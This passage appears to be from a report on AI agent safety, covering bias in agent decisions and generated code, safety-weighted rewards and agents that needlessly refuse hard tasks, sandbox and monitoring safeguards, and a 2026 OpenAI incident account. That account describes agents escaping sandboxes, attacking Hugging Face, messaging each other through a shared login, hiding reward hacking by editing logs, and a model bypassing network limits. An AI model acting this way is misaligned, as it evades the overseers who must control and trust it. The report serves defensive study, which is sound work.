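The method made this contrast more likely. In the flood case, GPT-4o had to estimate how likely each character would be to evacuate when it invented them, so stereotypes could enter before the decision itself. Without the character descriptions, the race and gender gaps in that case disappeared. GPT-3, a much older model, showed significant gaps in all 12 cases when asked but in only two when acting. Its characters mostly made the same choice whatever their group, so part of the increase in later models may come from their getting better at playing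 a role.

These characters also made choices about their own lives, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would judge job applicants. They are more relevant to a personal agent that guesses what its user wants. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that books a flight with two stops because it assumes the user won't pay for a direct one.

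Alexander and colleagues applied the same method to everyday activities with GPT-5.4 and collected 506 cases with significant gaps. In 20 cases that offered a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. The collection shows that such gaps occur in many areas of life, but not how common they are, because the researchers discarded scenarios without a gap and tried up to three replacements for each.

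### Bias in code that models write

A biased rule in a program is easier to test for than a biased judgment, because anyone can run the program on two people who differ in one respect. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested programs this way for 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit or a university award. One function, meant to identify people suited to journalism, excluded anyone listed as transgender.

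Four older models each wrote five programs per task. The share of working programs that treated people differently because of a sensitive attribute was 28.3% for CodeLlama-70B, 36.3% for Claude 3 Haiku, 40.1% for Google's codechat-bison and 60.6% for GPT-3.5. Among the programs biased by race, those from GPT-3.5 tended to favour Black people, while those from codechat-bison tended to favour white people.

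The test made bias more likely by listing attributes such as religion and gender among the data the program could use. It also counted education and employment status as sensitive, and these accounted for much of GPT-3.5's total. Its rates of 20.9% for gender and 19.4% for race are still high for tasks that gave no reason to use either attribute.

### Whether reasoning reduces bias

Step-by-step reasoning could help a model detect an unfair rule or justify one. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine open models with and without reasoning on programs for hiring, college admission and medical treatment. With reasoning, the share of programs whose scoring differed by group fell on average from 64% to 40%.

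Much of that improvement came from models whose code got worse. An automatic checker rated the code's quality from 0 to 1, and these are the figures for six of the nine models:

| Model | Bias rate without reasoning | With reasoning | Code quality without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
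| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Bias fell most in the four models whose quality also fell most. Across the other five, the average bias rate fell only from about 0.61 to 0.56. The bias test checks for scoring rules that mention a sensitive attribute, so a program with no proper scoring rule would pass. Some of the measured fall in bias may therefore come from broken programs.

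Models could still write unfair code after reasoning about fairness. In one example, a model reminded itself to avoid disadvantaging any group, then wrote a program that gave extra points to men and to applicants labelled as minorities.

Rabbi and colleagues got a worse result from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and mentioned fairness. The share of biased programs rose from 60.6% to 72.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 40.1% to 55.5% for codechat-bison, and changed little for the other two models. The two studies used different models, prompts and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to rely on reasoning to reduce bias.

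Tests outside programming also gave mixed results. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared three reasoning models, which had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, with their ordinary counterparts. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, all three reasoning models were more biased. One with 32 billion parameters had a bias score of 5.2, compared with 1.0 for its counterpart. On questions with a clear answer, two of the three were less biased.

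*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) calls step-by-step prompting a superficial and unreliable remedy for gender bias. Some models repeated benchmark text word for word in their reasoning, which suggests they had seen it in training. Asking for reasoning had no consistent effect on the gap between groups in Morla and colleagues' tests.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

No published experiment appears to have isolated how reinforcement learning for tool use affects social bias. The closest evidence, from training on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, is conflicting.

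*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned ones. When the models were given ordinary instructions, a judging model found stereotypes in 4.91% of replies from the instruction-tuned models, 10.50% from models that had imitated a stronger model's reasoning, and 14.40% from models trained with GRPO.

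The gap between 4.91% and 14.40% can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. At least one of the GRPO models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, had learned from a stronger model's answers before its reinforcement learning began, which could explain part of the increase.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) avoids this problem by testing saved versions of one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, from different points in training. The test measures how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a near-identical alternative, so a score of 0.5 would mean no overall preference. The score barely changed during reinforcement learning with checkable answers, from 0.599 before it began to 0.594 after 1,400 steps. But preferring one sentence to another is very different from making a decision with tools, and a larger model might respond differently to the same training.

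To test whether training in tool use makes agents more or less prejudiced, researchers would need to give one model the same tools and matched applicants before and after that training, and compare the change with that of a control trained on something else. Until someone runs this test, claims about the training's effect on prejudice are guesses.

### Preferences among tools and suppliers

Agents also favour certain programming languages, tools and vendors. This differs from social bias because it does not necessarily affect any group of people.

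Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models ten kinds of task, such as weather forecasts, each with five tools that could do the job. A neutral model would choose each tool, and each position in the list of tools, 20% of the time. The researchers measured what share of choices would have to change to reach that balance for tools and for positions. The average of the two shares was between 25% and 38%, depending on the model.

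How closely a tool's description matched the user's request best predicted how often models chose it. Further training on text full of one supplier's descriptions also raised Qwen3-8B's use of that supplier's tool from 0.6% to 12.8%. The proposed remedy is to have a second model list the tools that can do the job and then pick one at random. Almost every tool it listed was suitable, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

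Such preferences can cost users money and distort markets, but Blankenstein and colleagues state that their work involves no sensitive attributes such as race or gender. A preference for certain tools can also disadvantage groups of people when those tools serve some groups worse than others. For example, an agent might habitually choose a speech-recognition service that handles some accents badly. Choosing tools at random would reduce the agent's preference for that service, but speakers with those accents would still be served badly whenever the agent used it.

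### Remedies and their limits

Matched-pair audits provide the most direct evidence of unequal treatment. They are easy to run on a script, which usually gives the same answer each time. Auditing a model's own judgments takes more work because its answers can vary between runs, and detecting gaps of one or two points takes thousands of pairs. Names suggest social class as well as race, so an audit that varies names can't fully separate reactions to the two.

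An audit can also miss bias that appears only under conditions it didn't test. Morla and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions against bias worked in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the applications included realistic detail.

Removing a variable works well if it is irrelevant and no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Deleting postcodes from the retailer's data would remove that rule, but the script might then use applicants' schools, which can also reflect where they grew up. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested 12 models and found that recent ones had largely lost explicit race and gender bias but were still biased by educational background. Removing all group labels would also prevent the retailer from computing the ratio of 0.6.

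Rabbi and colleagues built a more systematic version of this remedy. One agent lists the attributes a task requires and restricts all others, and other agents check the finished code and rewrite any rule that doesn't follow the list. Compared with a single coding agent, this cut bias by 65.1% and raised a score for using the right attributes from 75.8% to 84.0%. They tested it only with GPT-3.5. The agents would also keep a biased rule if the request seemed to call for it, for example if the retailer asked for applicants who live nearby.

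Telling agents to be fair does not always make the code they write fairer. Rabbi and colleagues found that telling every agent in a team to be fair produced more biased code than telling none of them. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026), agents built prediction programs that were supposed to work equally well for all skin tones. One agent ignored a vague request for fairness. When the instructions named specific methods, it used them in every program, but the programs were no fairer.

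Developers can also put fairness into the reward. For a screening script, the reward might be

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,|p_A-p_B|$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two groups' pass rates and λ sets the weight of the gap. With λ at 1, the retailer's script would lose 0.12. The agent could avoid the penalty by dropping the postcode rule, but also by rejecting 12 more people from group A, however well qualified they were. A penalty for changing the decision when only a person's group changes would prevent that, though it wouldn't catch the postcode rule unless the test changed the postcode too.

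Rewarding models for fairness has worked in tests of written text. *BiasGRPO* (2026) lowered a model's combined score for biased and hostile writing from 0.0293 to 0.0140, and *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) raised a fairness score from 0.74 to 0.93. Neither paper tested agents making decisions or writing code. The method also relies on a fair judge.

Human reviewers can recognise problems that no formula covers, but they have stereotypes too. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 US adults pairs of biased cases and asked which case in each pair deserved review more. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic. People based their choices less on the size of the gap between groups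 than on how serious or widely relevant the situation seemed.

Whether reviewers catch unfair treatment also depends on what they see. A reviewer who checks rejected applications one at a time cannot notice a 12-point gap between groups. Reading the retailer's script before it runs can reveal the postcode rule, but the reviewer has to know the area well enough to realise whom it excludes.

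## Safeguards in training and in use

The fairness penalty for a screening script is one case of a more general remedy, in which developers score an agent's conduct as well as its results. SafeSearch and the penalty on harmful search directions apply the same idea to refusal. The simplest version of such a reward is

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,h$$

where $h$ is 1 if a grader finds that the attempt did harm and 0 if not, and λ is the weight given to safety.

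### How much weight to give safety

Suppose a company trains an agent to free disk space on its servers, and the agent can settle into one of three habits. Deleting files quickly completes 90% of tasks but destroys something valuable in 10%. Checking each file first completes 70% and destroys something in 1%. Declining every task completes nothing and harms nothing. The average rewards would be:

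| Habit | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes quickly | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9.10 |
| Checks first | 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ, the weight on the penalty for lost files, is 1, training favours quick deletion because the extra completed tasks are worth more than the penalty. When λ is 100, training favours declining every task, even though checking before deleting is nearly always safe. Training favours checking first when λ is between about 2.2 and 70.

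Grading errors narrow that range. If the grader wrongly reports harm in another 5% of careful attempts, declining becomes the best policy once λ passes about 12. If the grader detects only a fifth of the real damage, a weight of 10 has the effect of a weight of 2, and quick deletion is again the best policy.

The right weight also differs between tasks. If careful work completes a hard task only 5% of the time and carries the same 1% risk, declining scores higher at any weight above 5. A developer who sets λ at 10 for every task will therefore get an agent that works carefully on ordinary tasks but needlessly refuses hard ones.

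### Execute, refuse or verify

Another approach is to reward the agent for handling different kinds of request differently. Sha and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, sort requests into benign, malicious and sensitive. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user to confirm sensitive ones, such as deleting a folder of temporary files. If a tool returns planted instructions, the agent should warn the user and wait for an answer.

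Researchers trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters in a simulated environment, using 20,000 requests and 5,000 tool outputs written by a DeepSeek model. On a sensitive request, the agent earns the reward only if it asks for confirmation and then obeys the answer, which the simulation picks at random. Asking for confirmation on a benign request earns nothing, so the agent can't do well by asking every time.

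The rule for malicious requests at first penalised only tool calls in the proper format, so the models could still try to use tools without the usual markers. To fix this, the team added a classifier that checks whether the reply is a clear refusal.

These are the 14-billion-parameter model's scores before training, after training on user requests alone, and after training on both requests and tool outputs:

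| Test | Before | Requests only | Requests and tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own malicious requests (higher is safer) | 5.6 | 97.3 | 99.2 |
| Public set of risky requests (higher is safer) | 31.9 | 88.8 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent, a public test of planted instructions (lower is safer) | 12.4 | 51.4 | 3.0 |
| Team's own ordinary tasks (higher is better) | 75.0 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| Berkeley leaderboard, a public test of tool calls (higher is better) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

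The paper's abstract describes the agents as "preserving strong utility on benign tasks". That holds for the team's own test, but on the Berkeley leaderboard the larger model lost 28 points and the smaller one lost only four. The smaller model also lost about 20 points on BFCL-Live, a version of the leaderboard's test.

The public tests also give the best evidence of how well the training transfers to unfamiliar tools, since the team's own malicious requests came from a DeepSeek model, as the training data did. Transfer was uneven. Training on requests alone made the larger model about four times as vulnerable to planted instructions, so an agent that learns to distrust malicious users doesn't necessarily learn to distrust malicious tools. Adding tool outputs to the training fixed that problem but lost most of the gain on the public set of risky requests.

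### Scoring conduct against written criteria

RUBAS, a method developed by Loye and colleagues, uses a checklist to assess each attempt during training, because a single verdict doesn't identify which part was unsafe. The checklist covers the choice of tools, the details passed to them, the reply to the user, and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 wrote the tasks and a separate checklist for each. Simple programs check every item except refusal, which a model judges.

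If the agent meets a weighted share $p_i$ of the items for aspect $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that aspect, the main part of the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i-1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

so that each aspect scores between −1 and 1. Two smaller rules penalise attempts that run out of space before finishing and attempts that leave out the reasoning.

Suppose a user makes a vague request to clear unnecessary files, and the items for tool choice are listing the files first, with weight 1, and asking before deleting, with weight 3. An agent that lists the files and deletes them without asking earns a quarter of the total weight, so it scores −0.5 for tool choice. If it scores 1 on the other three aspects and all four count equally, its reward is about 0.63. An agent that asks and waits might score 0 for helpfulness, because the disk is still full, and 1 on the other three aspects, for a reward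 of 0.75. Tripling the weight of tool choice widens the gap, giving the first agent 0.25 and the second 0.83.

The paper's case study uses a request like this one. Most of the models trained by other methods deleted the files, while the RUBAS model asked first.

The training set had 2,353 cases, of which 2,000 were harmful requests, 235 were sensitive and 118 were benign. After training, Qwen3-8B's average risk score over four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. The model lost little usefulness despite seeing few benign cases, and its score on the Berkeley leaderboard fell from 83.7 to 79.5.

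It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the checklists. Loye and colleagues also trained the model with simple rules adapted from Sha and colleagues, which lowered the risk score to 24.2%, about three quarters of the improvement achieved with the checklists. On Qwen3-14B, the two methods had almost the same risk score, 24.8% for RUBAS and 26.4% for the rules. The checklists mattered more on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the rules left the model unable to use tools, while RUBAS lowered the risk score from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly improved tool use.

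After RUBAS training, attacks that inserted hostile text directly into the prompt still succeeded against Qwen3-14B 78% of the time, a weakness the averages don't show.

Leaving out one aspect at a time raised some scores and lowered others. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell by 12 points without the items on the reply. Removing the items on the details passed to tools raised its safety score by about six points but lowered its usefulness by about four.

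The training tasks used 805 tools from existing benchmarks and datasets, and the main results don't separate familiar tools from new ones. Good scores on four public tests suggest some transfer, but the scenarios were all synthetic. Loye and colleagues advise developers to add runtime monitoring and human confirmation for high-impact actions.

### Repairing the training tasks

The reward for a task can outweigh a safety penalty, so it helps to fix tasks that reward cheating. The most obvious fix is to remove unsolvable tasks, which loses little because the model learns nothing useful from them. But it is difficult to tell an impossible task from a hard one. Deleting every ExploitGym task that OpenAI's models had failed to solve, for example, might also delete the best tests for a stronger model.

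Developers close shortcuts by moving answers out of the agent's reach, for example by keeping a reference program on a separate machine or removing the solution from a project's version history. OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but those fixes don't address any it hasn't observed.

Developers find agents' new shortcuts by reviewing rollouts, which works only if the records are accurate. During the July incident, some agents tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and the agents discussed these attempts openly in their chains of thought. Developers should be careful about penalising the cheating they discover this way, because if training penalises only the cheating that an agent mentions, an agent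 that cheats silently scores better.

The last repair is to reward agents for honestly reporting failure. Suppose that on an unsolvable task, an honest report receives a reward of 0.3, an undetected cheat receives 1 and a detected cheat receives 0. Honesty then has the higher expected reward only if reviewers catch more than 70% of cheats. If a detected cheat receives −1 instead, that threshold falls to 35%.

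Rewarding every report of failure would encourage agents to call difficult tasks broken. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. To check such reports, the developer has to know which tasks are broken, perhaps because it broke some of them on purpose.

Repairing a task doesn't remove a habit that the model has already learned from it. Twelve days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and the models derived from it.

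### Limits on a running agent

No training method described so far removes every failure, so developers also limit what an agent can do while it works.

| Safeguard | Harm it reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Damage to the host computer and to other tasks | Actions through outside accounts and services that the agent can reach |
| Network limits | Data theft, attacks on outsiders, malicious downloads | Damage inside the environment, misuse of approved connections |
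| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Actions beyond the task, later use of stolen keys | Harm that the task's own permissions allow |
| Caps on memory, time and spending | Crashes and runaway programs | Harm that needs few resources, such as one deletion |
| Backups | Permanent loss of data | Leaked data, sent messages, hours of disruption |
| Human approval | Mistakes that a person would recognise in time | Steps that look harmless, requests approved unread |
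| Review of actions and reasoning | Misconduct that becomes clear over several steps | Harm done before anyone responds, misconduct the reviewer doesn't recognise |

The PocketOS deletion shows why the choice of safeguards matters. A container would not have helped, because the agent deleted the database through the hosting company's service. A token that could manage only web domains would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have reduced it to an inconvenience. In the cryptography experiment, the container worked as intended, and a memory cap on the program itself might have kept even the container from crashing. None of the first five safeguards would have changed the retailer's biased shortlist, because producing it broke no technical limit.

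*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud combines several of these safeguards in a commercial service. Each session runs in its own virtual machine, which isolates an agent more strongly than a container because it has its own operating system instead of sharing the host's. The service destroys the machine when the session ends, along with any malicious program the agent left there. Access depends on short-lived tokens with limited permissions.

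By default, the service blocks incoming traffic and traffic between sessions. An agent that has picked up a private file could still send it out unless the customer limits outgoing traffic too. The company also leaves protection against prompt injection to its customers. The paper is useful as a description of a design, but its evaluation is labeled as based on hypothetical data and provides little evidence of how well the design works.

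A person can take control of an AgentBay session at any moment. For instance, the agent can pause at a login page while the user types the password, so the user doesn't have to give it to the agent. The agent continues working in the account after the user logs in, so this protects only the password.

Network limits are harder to apply because much useful work requires downloads. OpenAI ran its package store for this reason, but many tasks shared the same login to it. Agents used that login to leave each other messages without having to bypass any security controls. A separate login for each task would have made this harder.

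Reviewers need to see enough of what agents do, as well as judge it well. In 2026, OpenAI used automatic monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Clement Delangue described paying close attention to agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring". Thaman found that agents sometimes cheat without explaining it in their reasoning, so reviewers also have to check the agents' actions.

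### Approval fatigue

Human approval can prevent an irreversible mistake if the person reads the request. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a week and one of those requests is dangerous. Since almost all the requests are harmless, the user soon learns that reading them is usually a waste of time. If a bored user notices 30% of dangerous requests, they will approve the other 70%, despite all the interruptions.

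Showing the user fewer, better-chosen requests would help. Suppose a second model screens the requests first, approving 95% of the harmless ones itself and passing 90% of the dangerous ones to the user. The user then sees about 11 requests a week, of which roughly one in 12 is dangerous. If that keeps the user alert enough to catch 80% of the dangerous requests that reach them, the two checks together catch 72%. Dangerous requests that the screening model misses are a new risk, because no person sees them.

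These numbers are invented, and the real effect on people who use agents all day is uncertain. Codex has an optional mode built on the same principle. A second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In OpenAI's test on a set of records from the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This result is encouraging but preliminary, and flagrant hacking is easier to recognise than an ordinary deletion in the wrong folder.

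User fatigue also limits what training can achieve. Sha and colleagues trained agents to ask for approval and obey the answer, using a simulated user who was as likely to say no as yes. If a real user approved nearly everything, many harmful actions would still go ahead after the agent asked.

### Why layers fail together

Developers stack safeguards so that one catches what another misses. How well this works depends on whether they fail on the same cases:

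$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses, given that the first did})$$

If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, only 1% of those actions get past both. If the second check misses 60% of the actions that got past the first, 6% get past both. If the two checks miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second check adds no protection.

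Safeguards can fail together for obvious reasons. A model that reviews the work of another copy of itself is likely to overlook the same things, and two monitors that read only the chain of thought will both miss an agent that doesn't write down its intentions. Shared infrastructure is a less obvious cause. On 9 July an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. A second agent did the same and then tried to reach the internet, but the network controls, a second layer of defence, stopped it. However, both the agents and the internet could exchange data with the package store, so a flaw in the store gave the agent a way around those controls. OpenAI has since concluded that each of its security goals needs several independent controls.

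Average miss rates can also understate how often safeguards will fail against a persistent agent. Tests usually measure these rates on a fixed set of actions, but an agent that keeps looking for a way around the safeguards will concentrate on actions that every layer is bad at catching.

Unlike layered prevention, where one working layer is enough, incident response requires every step to work: a monitor must detect the problem, an alert must reach someone, and the stop command must take effect. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works only about 73% of the time.

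### OpenAI's plan and what followed

OpenAI published its corrective plan on 26 August 2026, in four parts:

- **Security:** High-risk work must run in virtual machines, with two separate layers of network limits and no direct or indirect route to the internet beyond a controlled cache of web pages. OpenAI's own models regularly search for weaknesses.
- **Monitoring:** Automatic monitors must read the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
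- **Alignment:** Training adds graders that assess how an agent completed its task, and sets thresholds for stepping in when misconduct rises during a training run.
- **Incident response:** Clearer rules determine when staff must pass on a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test favoured the monitors, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour.

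On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

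The monitoring part of the plan worked far better than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to connect the break-in to its own agents. The network limits and the shutdown failed. If the alert was of the most severe kind, staff also broke the 30-minute rule by a wide margin.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI chose to start a new training run instead of continuing with the model that had escaped. Days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term goal is for developers to produce safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based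 arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though it calls that standard aspirational.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company's own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes an offline replacement for the internet and a large-scale test in which its strongest models attacked the new barriers. The problems they found included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. The test was meant to find such weaknesses, but the results also show that the August design still had some. OpenAI has since resumed frontier training.

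OpenAI has also changed its shutdown process, and in November it set out its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and a model used in research stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The order was the weak point in September, so the 35-second limit helps little unless the automatic trigger works or a person gives the order promptly.

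OpenAI reports other incidents on a page it keeps updating, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Disclosure has sometimes been slow. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities didn't hear of it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

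There is less evidence about the alignment part of the plan. The August documents describe the new graders but give no results for them, and the September escape shows only that at least one model in training would still leave its permitted environment to get an answer.

OpenAI acknowledges that the plan has brought significant costs and delays to its research. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and moved staff from other work to security and alignment. Offline training may also make agents less useful, because a copy of the internet can't include everything an agent will meet on the real one. These drawbacks affect a company immediately, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders like Hugging Face, whose systems the agents would otherwise attack.

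## What the ethics literature recommends for agent research

Safeguards burden some people and benefit others, and codes of research ethics address this imbalance by giving researchers duties to everyone their work affects. Computer security researchers needed such a code long before agents existed, because scanning the internet or studying a criminal network can affect thousands of people who never agreed to take part.

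In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which sets out four principles for research on computer systems:

- Respect for persons: people should take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. Researchers must also consider people who are not subjects of the study but whom it affects.
- Beneficence: researchers should assess likely harms and benefits systematically, reduce the harms and increase the benefits.
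- Justice: the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly on different people.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

The first three come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which underlies US rules on medical and behavioural research.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a coding agent can find security flaws in small charities' websites. Respect for persons means getting the charities' permission first. Beneficence means considering whether the team could learn as much from copies of the sites, at less risk. Justice counts against choosing charities for being unlikely to notice or complain, especially if large companies will benefit most from the findings. Entering a computer system without permission is also a crime in many countries.

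### What conferences require

The Menlo Report has no means of enforcement, but conferences can enforce ethical standards by refusing to publish papers, since publishing at a few large conferences matters a great deal to researchers' careers.

| Conference | What authors must do | When ethics can lead to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | Follow a code of ethics and complete a checklist | If the checklist is missing, or in extreme cases on ethical grounds alone |
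| ICLR (machine learning) | Follow a code of ethics; a separate ethics statement is optional | If the work breaches the code, but not merely because it has no statement |
| USENIX Security, 2026 rules | Include an appendix on ethical considerations | If the appendix is missing, or if the committee finds the research unethical |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Deal responsibly with any flaws they find, normally by warning the makers | If the committee finds the research unethical |

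At NeurIPS, answering "no" or "not applicable" to a checklist question is not in itself a reason for rejection. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper, but the programme chairs decide whether to reject it.

Security conferences pay more attention than NeurIPS does to how researchers did the work. USENIX Security asks authors to identify everyone the research could affect and to justify both doing it and publishing it. None of the 16 items on the NeurIPS checklist directly addresses whether the experiments could have harmed outsiders. Two items cover crowdsourcing and human subjects, but most agent papers involve neither. A team whose agent attacked a stranger's server would have to report it under the general question about the code of ethics.

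Conference review also comes late, since a committee can refuse a paper about a harmful experiment only after the harm has happened. It doesn't cover internal tests that a company never submits.

### Answering that a paper poses no risk

Ethics statements show how researchers interpret these duties. The eight papers discussed here were chosen as examples, so they can't show how common any practice is.

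*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that improves its own notes. The agent writes a description of each part of a program, tries to rebuild the program from the descriptions alone, and revises them when tests fail. *SpecForge* answers the NeurIPS question about safeguards with "not applicable" and gives the reason "The paper poses no such risks."

SpecForge's answer of "not applicable" is reasonable, because the NeurIPS question asks only about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models or image generators. SpecForge released code and a benchmark, not a new model. The answer does not claim that a self-improving coding agent is harmless. Its wording is almost the same as NeurIPS's own definition of "not applicable", and the NeurIPS guidance adds that many papers need no such safeguards.

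Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that better coding agents may make it easier to produce software at scale, "including in harmful settings", and that their method does not remove the need for human oversight. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, also answered "not applicable" on safeguards, but explained more fully that they released a training method for benchmark tasks and no pretrained model or scraped dataset.

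A checklist with questions mainly about models and data can miss releases of software built around an existing model, even though such software can greatly increase what the model can do. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code while the underlying model stays fixed. Its score on a standard set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers switched the underlying model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the finished agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

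### Isolating experiments and keeping records

Isolation is the easiest advice to follow, and both of the following papers describe it as their main precaution. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 138 long tasks, such as building a board game, that required them to run commands. According to its ethics statement, all evaluations took place in isolated containers with controlled network access, to prevent harm to the host computers. But according to the paper's description of its methods, the agent worked in a separate "isolated workspace", while the container ran the finished product and recorded the results for grading elsewhere. The statement would be more useful if it specified how the team confined the agent's own commands. The agents could also search the web, and protecting the host computer does not prevent harm to the websites they reach.

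In *BOAD*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) designed teams of coding agents in which one agent assigns parts of a job to others. In their ethics statement, they list dangers such as deleting a user's files or downloading unauthorised packages, and report running all experiments in containers. They also recommend "responsible auditing and oversight" in real use, but don't specify what an auditor should look for.

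The paper's results suggest two faults that an auditor could check for. When the team of agents failed at a task that a single agent had solved, the coordinating agent had sometimes accepted a mistaken report from another agent without checking it. Single agents often edited code unrelated to the bug. The paper presents these faults only as causes of poor performance. Ethics statements may often leave out useful findings like these because researchers don't think of an ordinary failure as an ethical matter.

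For agents that change themselves, Zhang and colleagues also recommend keeping a record of every code change and test result, as they did, so that developers can trace the source of a problem and return to an earlier version. A full run took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents, few enough for a person to read every change. Commercial training produces millions of rollouts, so commercial developers need software to choose which records people read.

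Rollback also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. A record is useful only if the agent can't alter it, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter records in July 2026. Zhang and colleagues reduced both problems by running their agents in sandboxes with limited network access and by never using them for real software development.

### Publishing an attack

Research on attacks is harder to judge, because both defenders and attackers can learn from a paper that describes a weakness. In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) built an agent that automatically searches for weaknesses in coding agents and records which attacks succeed. In tests of one coding agent on 810 risky requests, RedCodeAgent found 82 weaknesses that every comparison method had missed.

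The researchers released their code but restricted access to the full set of successful attacks and to the agent's memory of them. The restriction makes the work harder to misuse, but it also makes it harder for developers without access to check their own products for the same weaknesses. The tests included two commercial coding assistants, Cursor and Codeium, but the ethics statement does not mention whether the researchers warned their makers. The IEEE symposium advises authors that a warning 45 to 90 days before publication normally meets their obligations.

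Wu and colleagues set no waiting period before publishing EVOMAL, the attack in which agents copy harmful code from poisoned skills, and included a defence in the same paper. They argued that the weakness is common to all agents that store and reuse their own skills, so no single company could repair it. They described the attack because defenders need to recognise it, but withheld realistic harmful programs. Their stand-in for ransomware, for example, changed at most five dummy files. Reviewers could examine the withheld material privately to check the work.

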